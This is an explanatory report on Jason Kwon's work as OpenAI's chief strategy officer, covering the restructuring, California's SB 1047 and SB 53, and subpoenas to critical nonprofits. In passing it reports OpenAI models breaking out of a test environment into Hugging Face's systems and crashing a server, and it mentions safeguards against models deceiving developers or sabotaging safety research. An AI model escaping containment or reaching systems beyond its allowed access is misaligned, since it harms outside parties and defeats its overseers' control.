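# Jason Kwon as OpenAI's chief strategy officer: the restructuring, California's AI bills and the subpoenas to critics

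## Kwon's job at OpenAI and the restructuring of 2024–2025

Jason Kwon is the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and oversees its legal and policy work. In 2024 and 2025 that work included OpenAI's change from a company run by a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. It also included the company's positions on two California AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and its subpoenas for documents from nonprofits that had criticised it.

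Kwon worked as a software engineer and product manager early in his career. He has a law degree from Berkeley, and before OpenAI he was an associate at the law firm Goodwin, assistant general counsel at Khosla Ventures and general counsel of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment fund. He was OpenAI's chief strategy officer by May 2024. Two speaker biographies from 2026 list policy, legal matters, risk, social impact research and international work among his responsibilities. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon* also lists "people" (personnel). GASA's *Jason Kwon*, apparently the later of the two, omits personnel and adds marketing and communications.

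Kwon may not have kept communications for long. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker from Uber to run it from early December, and she reports to the company's president, Greg Brockman (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). Forlini does not mention Kwon, so it is unclear what happens to the rest of his responsibilities.

His relation to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, is also unclear from outside. An OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky, in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, that Lehane leads the policy team, which on paper is part of Kwon's remit, as the general counsel presumably is. OpenAI also told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, gathers evidence in lawsuits, and pointed to Kwon's public posts about it. Kwon speaks for the company on policy too. When OpenAI hired the former White House adviser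 Dean Ball in June 2026 to work on policy for frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), Kwon gave the welcoming statement in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign restrictive agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. According to an excerpt reproduced by the blogger Hasnain, Vox had obtained a separation letter with Kwon's signature. The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, their share in the company. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he added.

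According to Gizmodo's summary of the same documents, Altman and Diane Yoon, a former head of personnel, signed the equity provisions along with Kwon, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI then began to release most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company.

Kwon accepted responsibility for the delay. Vox objected that a letter he had signed stated the condition in plain language, which is hard to reconcile with a team having to discover it. A signature on a form letter is weak evidence of what the signer had in mind, but it is clearer evidence of Kwon's personal involvement than anything that has surfaced about the restructuring.

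### The old structure and the plan to end it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as people in every area, benefits all of humanity. That phrase has legal weight because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are everybody, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out.

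By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for frontier models. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes how they set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, and wrote into its operating agreement that its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". They also capped each investor's returns at a fixed multiple of the investment. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times, an investor who put in $1 million could take out at most $10 million, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI produced enormous profits, and would have no effect in ordinary times.

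The nonprofit's board demonstrated its control over OpenAI in November 2023 by firing Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control from then on.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept only the power of a minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the plan, estimates that the nonprofit would have received between 9% and 19% of the company. The estimate is based on press reports in January 2025 that put the stake at about $30 billion, when OpenAI's last valuation was $157 billion and it was raising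 money at a reported $340 billion.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could block the plan, and both were already looking at it. Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when the first news of a conversion came out, and she worked with Bonta. In April 2025 a group of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. AI researchers, academics and former OpenAI employees were among the signatories of Not For Private Gain, a letter to both attorneys general.

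### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice cited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

Under the revised plan, the for-profit arm would still become a PBC and the profit caps would still be removed. SoftBank had invested $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, and its finance chief said that for SoftBank "nothing has really changed". Page Hedley, a former employee who had signed the Not For Private Gain letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on the critics' concerns.

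The main issue was the legal duty of the people who run the company. Under the old operating agreement, the mission came before profit. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects and the stated public benefit. A nonprofit that can dismiss those directors has some influence over them, but directors do not breach their duty merely by striking the balance in favour of profit. The duty to balance is also hard to enforce. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that legal scholars could not find a single case of a court holding a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission.

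Lovely had obtained a 13-page letter, dated 15 May 2025, in which OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) opens with polite praise for the "critical work of civic leaders" and then accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". Much of the letter is about Musk, who was suing the company and had a rival firm, xAI, and his name appears nearly twenty times. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, including Musk, had sponsored a "false narrative" for commercial gain, and that arguments against the restructuring "echo those of OpenAI's competitors".

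The critics denied the connection. Not For Private Gain told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the petitioners, complained that OpenAI was now "implying that we are working with Musk" while sending the coalition's members friendly emails about partnership. Nothing Lovely quotes from the letter shows that Musk had funded or directed the petitioners. The fact that they made the same argument as Musk is poor evidence that he was behind them, particularly because the argument is about a charity's legal duties and would occur to any charity lawyer.

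The lawyers did make a substantive case in the letter. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure. Lovely says this contradicts press reports that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but a round can attract more money than it needs and still put some investors off. SoftBank's clawback right is better evidence for OpenAI's claim that investors cared about the structure. The lawyers' claim about lost investors does not settle whether investors needed so much change.

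### What the attorneys general approved

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". Together, the two states had obtained 20 concessions.

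After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the PBC, a stake then worth some $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The table condenses Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
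|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The mission | No priority for the mission | The mission alone in safety and security decisions; a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them, can halt a release |
| AGI, once it exists | Nonprofit governs it | No provision | No special right |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps; a warrant of undisclosed size |
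| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% | 9–19% | 26% |

The most important concession is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This restores, for those issues, the priority the mission had across the whole company under the old agreement. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board, and it can stop the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

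Other concessions keep the attorneys general involved. The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, its senior executives must be available to meet the two offices every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before a change of control or of mission. It also had a year to find a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, does not serve on the PBC's board.

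Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. Its main worry was the overlap between the boards. The Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards, and in October 2025 all of them did except Kolter. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so a director they consider too keen on the mission has reason to fear removal. The coalition also disliked the warrant because it rewards the Foundation for fast growth at times when caution might serve the public better. It regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission can conflict, and gave the example of lobbying, which is in Kwon's part of the company.

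In its letter of 15 May, OpenAI answered that the PBC would remain "subject to the Nonprofit's control, just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". The nonprofit does have a good deal of control, since it appoints every director and can halt a product. But "just as" is wrong, because the nonprofit gave up its management of the business and its claim on all profit above the caps. In return it received a much larger ordinary stake. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a good deal, because OpenAI has published neither the old caps nor the full terms of the warrant.

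In the public accounts, only Kwon's job links him to the restructuring. He oversaw both legal work and government relations, and the long negotiations with two attorneys general involved both, so it would be odd if he had stayed out of them. But Delaware's announcement does not mention him, and neither do Frazier and Lovely. There is no known testimony or public statement by Kwon about the restructuring.

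### The concessions a year later

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements provision by provision. The coalition is an interested party, because two of the review's five authors work for Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that had received one of OpenAI's demands for documents. Its verdicts are still fairly restrained. It rates 13 of 20 provisions as compliant or presumed compliant, often because no public evidence suggests otherwise. It finds three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the PBC's directors.

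The doubt about the mission-only rule comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. These look like bad safety decisions, but they do not show that directors weighed stockholders' financial interests, which the rule forbids. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard of the earlier warnings.

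Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is better evidence that the committee's powers are real. He testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. However, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had its own staff to oversee the PBC, and the committee consists of part-time directors.

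On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the second director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the deal, accepts that this met the requirement about six weeks early, and adds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also questions their independence in business matters. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares.

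The first annual report on the mission had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote, and it seems not to have come out by early December 2026, although it was due in late October on the plainest reading of "annually". Critics have meanwhile returned to Bonta. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a check on whether the Foundation's governance protects it against conflicts of interest.

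### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had committed themselves to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, that this created a charitable trust, and that they broke the trust and enriched themselves when they turned the lab into a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, payable to charity, and an order to unwind the for-profit structure.

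OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company. OpenAI countersued in April 2025. The outcome of its counterclaims is unclear, because Goldman's report of the verdict and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) cover only Musk's claims.

Encode filed an amicus brief, a legal argument that an outsider submits to inform the court, against the restructuring. The suit had also opened discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. During discovery, each side can use subpoenas to legally demand documents or testimony, even from people outside the case. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits that had criticised the company.

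After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, because they were filed too late. So no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust or whether they breached it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer.

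## OpenAI's positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Kwon signed OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047, whereas his part in the restructuring has to be inferred. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to make developers of frontier models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

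SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check each developer every year from 2026. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved any change to the thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. The attorney general could have sued for damages. For violations that caused harm or imminent danger, he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

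### Kwon's letter of August 2024

On 21 August, a week before the State Assembly passed the bill, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter with "OPPOSE" in its subject line. Kwon signed it and copied in Governor Gavin Newsom.

His first argument was that national security is the federal government's responsibility. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks need agencies with deep technical expertise, such as the US AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the intelligence services, and that states would weaken the federal effort if they hired from the same small pool of experts. The argument has some merit, since no state has the federal government's access to classified knowledge about weapons. But the bill left model testing to developers and their auditors, so California would have needed fewer experts than the argument suggests. The bill also required developers to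 consider the AI Safety Institute's guidance, and it did not apply where federal law overrode it.

Kwon also warned of "a patchwork of state laws" and argued that one set of federal rules would be better for innovation and would help the United States compete with China and shape global standards. Meeting many different state definitions and deadlines is a real cost for a company, but in August 2024 there was no federal equivalent of SB 1047. Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he described as including voluntary commitments, and to three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given the AI Safety Institute Congress's backing, and the others dealt with access to research resources and with education. None of these measures would have replaced the duties in SB 1047, and by March 2025 President Trump had rescinded the order, as Insurance Journal (2025)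 reported.

Kwon's third argument was that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Wiener's reply addresses the concern about companies relocating but not Lofgren's concern about withholding models, though Kwon offered no evidence that any developer would give up the California market.

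Finally, Kwon suggested that states write "targeted" policies on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centres and power plants. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mostly regulates. OpenAI later backed a targeted state bill, writing to Newsom in August 2026 in support of SB 1119, which concerns children's safety with companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026).

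Wiener replied the same day. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". He was right on the main point, though his statement is a little unfair if taken literally. Kwon named three provisions with disapproval: the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models. But in each case he objected to a state doing the regulating. He did not argue that a developer would be unable to write a protocol or shut down a model, or that the audits would cost too much.

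According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener said that OpenAI had acknowledged that the bill was implementable. This also went too far. Kwon wrote only that the company supported the intent behind "some of its provisions", and he did not discuss whether they would work.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amendments to SB 1047 on 19 and 22 August, one before and one after Kwon's letter, but no redrafting could have satisfied OpenAI, because it thought California should not legislate on the subject at all.

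### The veto

The tech industry was divided over SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the opponents, while OpenAI's rival Anthropic and Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support. Encode, then called Encode Justice, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were going.

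OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom rejected Kwon's leading argument. He wrote that he disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He shared Kwon's worry about innovation.

Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

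### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

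The big change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is that the state no longer sets a standard of care. A developer decides how much risk is acceptable, states this publicly, and is liable if it doesn't do what it said.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duties fall on | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
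| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | The developer's own, published and followed |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
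| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Late amendments made SB 53 milder. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Encode was again a sponsor, and Anthropic supported the bill.

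### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Before it wrote to Newsom about state rules, OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, the company proposed that firms voluntarily share data with the federal government in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. In a March 2025 interview carried by Insurance Journal, Chris Lehane suggested much the same exchange, in which companies would let the AI Safety Institute review their models and the government could protect them from liability and state rules.

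On August 11, OpenAI offered California a version of this bargain in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane alone signed the letter, which doesn't mention Kwon. It doesn't name SB 53 either, although it refers to requirements "being contemplated in California" and SB 53 was then before the legislature.

Under what OpenAI calls harmonization, compliance with federal or other standards would count as compliance with state law. Lehane asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant" if they signed a framework like the European Union's code of practice, a set of commitments for meeting the EU's AI Act. He asked for the same treatment for developers that made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI Safety Institute's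 successor.

A developer with $2 billion in revenue might agree to let CAISI test its models for national security risks, then release a new model without the public report that SB 53 requires and skip a test that its own framework promised. Under SB 53 as it stands, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. Under Lehane's proposal, read literally, he would have no case, because the developer became compliant when it signed with CAISI, even if the agreement did not mention public reports. If the developer had signed the European code instead, it would have taken on duties similar to California's but answered for them to officials in Brussels. OpenAI had already promised to sign the code and to work with CAISI, so it would have qualified by either route.

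Lehane had reasons for this position, since duplicate reviews waste effort and federal testers can use sensitive information that a state cannot get. He also feared that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. His argument on behalf of start-ups was weaker, because an earlier California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators were already adding a $100 million revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer. They later raised it to $500 million.

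Lehane's letter only made a proposal, and legislators could have attached conditions to it. SB 53 contains a small version of the idea with such conditions. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's, but only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard has broken California law.

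### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

Shortly after Newsom signed the bill, Kwon wrote on X: "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." He was answering Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had disclosed that OpenAI's subpoena asked him for his documents about SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces both men's posts. Calvin thought OpenAI had tried "to gut the bill" by waiving every requirement for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. He wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" when Lehane claimed that OpenAI had worked to improve the bill.

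Kwon has a reasonable argument if "oppose" means taking a formal position. Lobbyists in Sacramento do take such positions, as when the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations registered theirs on SB 53 as "opposed unless amended". Unlike Kwon's own letter on SB 1047, Lehane's letter to Newsom was not labelled as opposition. Lehane can also cite the incident-reporting clause as a step towards harmonization, though it is not known whether OpenAI's letter influenced it.

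On the substance, Calvin is closer to the truth. If California had adopted Lehane's sentence as written, SB 53 would have remained law, but OpenAI would have been exempt from enforcement. "Comments for harmonization" greatly understates that. Kwon's supporting evidence does not help him much either. He said OpenAI had been among the first to sign the European code and was one of the few labs to test its models with CAISI, but under the proposal those commitments would have released it from the state's requirements.

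His best point was a message he shared from the SB 1047 debate, in which OpenAI told employees they were free to sign a petition in favour of the bill. This is to OpenAI's credit, but it is irrelevant to what the company itself asked Newsom to do.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Frontier Governance Framework

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI faced its first public accusation of violating it within weeks. On 5 February the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained about the release. The group argued that the framework required safeguards at that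 level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Calvin replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

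OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is slightly awkward for the defence, because it advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This does not settle the matter, since a model can do long tasks under a user's direction without being autonomous in the relevant sense. Ambiguity may also be of limited use to OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

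On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document written with these laws in mind, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI presents it as the framework that SB 53 requires, and it also serves as the public summary that the European code calls for. It sorts the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and losing control of a model into three tiers each, but its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

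This division could matter in the next dispute. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, and OpenAI has now designated one document as that framework. In it, OpenAI says it will tailor its safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate", which is looser than the passage at issue in February. The company could argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework no longer breaches state law. A court might disagree, since SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, not by its title, and OpenAI itself writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

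The new framework is also evidence against some of the fears in Lehane's letter, because OpenAI met the publication requirements of California and the European Union with one document and without an exemption from either.

### Federal or state rules in 2026

OpenAI still prefers federal rules but has changed how it pursues them. Lehane told Politico that, with Congress deadlocked, the company was trying to get big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology reads it as a proposal to write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law.

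In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a national framework would serve the country best, and that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Kwon had made the same argument two years earlier. But Lehane also counted independent audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026, among the essential parts of a good state law.

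On 21 August 2026, two years to the day after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It was the first major lab to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

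The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it closely fits that incident. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of such a break-in, because its definition of a critical safety incident generally depends on death, injury or enormous damage, unless a model deceives its developer in a way that points to greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047's wider definition included autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

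Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could give OpenAI a "moat" by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. This worry is less serious because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company of that size can probably afford to watch what its models do during a test.

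Lehane and his global affairs team made all of these statements in 2026. Kwon is not known to have said publicly whether he still thinks California should leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

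## The 2025 subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI served Encode with a subpoena in Musk's lawsuit, demanding documents about the bill. Field (2025) reported in the Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October.

OpenAI had some reason to look for Musk's allies. In February 2025, Musk and several co-bidders offered $97.4 billion for the company. In counterclaims filed on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a "relentless" campaign to take it down, partly through attacks in the press. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk had to face those claims, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. If Musk had secretly paid for other groups' attacks on OpenAI, proof would have helped the company's case.

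Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came into the lawsuit because of the bid. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about assembling investors to finance it, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, according to the court filings that Fortune (2026) describes. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta on 18 June, before any of the nonprofits is known to have received a subpoena.

### The recipients

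Field names all seven nonprofits. In at least three cases OpenAI also sent a separate subpoena to someone who worked there.

| Recipient | Date | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | Early August 2025 | Filed an amicus brief in Musk's suit; campaigned against the restructuring; sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| The Midas Project, and its founder, Tyler Johnston | 19 August | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report; organised an open letter about the restructuring |
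| Future of Life Institute (FLI), and its president, Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August; FLI on 2 October | Works on large-scale risks from AI; no role in the restructuring campaigns reported |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Not known | Took part in the Not For Private Gain campaign |
| Ekō | Not known | Ran an online campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not known | Asked the attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets |
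| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By September | Criticised the move towards a for-profit |

Encode's dates come from Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025), and CANI's come from coverage of a September article in the San Francisco Standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* summarises that article and adds that some of the groups faced complaints from OpenAI as well as subpoenas.

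Encode is the only one of the seven known to have filed a brief in Musk's suit. Michael Page, a litigator who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in a post reproduced by thezvi that The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed none but, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. Page was hardly neutral, since he had worked with several of the recipients on the Not For Private Gain letter, but anyone can check his claim about the briefs against the court record.

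Of the nonprofits on the list, the San Francisco Foundation is the least likely to be a front for Musk. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the restructuring. There it told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI subpoenaed it anyway. A company in litigation doesn't have to take such a statement on trust, but a short question about Musk's money would have been enough to test it.

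### The nine requests to Encode

Early coverage made the subpoenas look narrower than they were. Gizmodo, following the Standard's September article, described demands for documents related to Musk and Meta, which in Calvin's case did not exist. Calvin knew that OpenAI had also asked about SB 53, but he did not disclose this until 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want the dispute to distract from it. Kwon replied the same day and posted the full list of nine requests, which thezvi transcribes.

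The wording of this document, generally called the Encode subpoena, distinguishes between "You" and "ENCODE", which suggests that it is the one OpenAI addressed to Calvin personally. According to Calvin, OpenAI requested information about funders and contacts with Musk in the subpoena to Encode's office, and his private messages in the one that came to his home.

Six of the nine requests concern Musk, Meta or a bid for OpenAI:

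- No. 1 asks for documents on any part that Musk, his companies or his associates played in founding Encode.
- No. 2 asks about their involvement in Encode's advocacy, lobbying and public statements on OpenAI or the lawsuit, and extends the question to Meta, Zuckerberg and FLI.
- No. 3 asks for all communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
- No. 4 asks about donations, grants, loans or investments from Musk, direct or indirect.
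- No. 8 asks whether Musk had a hand in the open letter about the restructuring.
- No. 9 asks for everything on the February 2025 letter of intent, or on any other bid for all or part of OpenAI.

Even some of these are broad. Because nos. 2 and 3 include FLI, Encode would have had to produce an email to that fellow AI safety nonprofit about OpenAI's board, even if it didn't mention Musk. Read literally, no. 9 covers a message from one employee to another sharing a news story about the bid. Still, an organisation that had never dealt with Musk could answer most of the six in one line.

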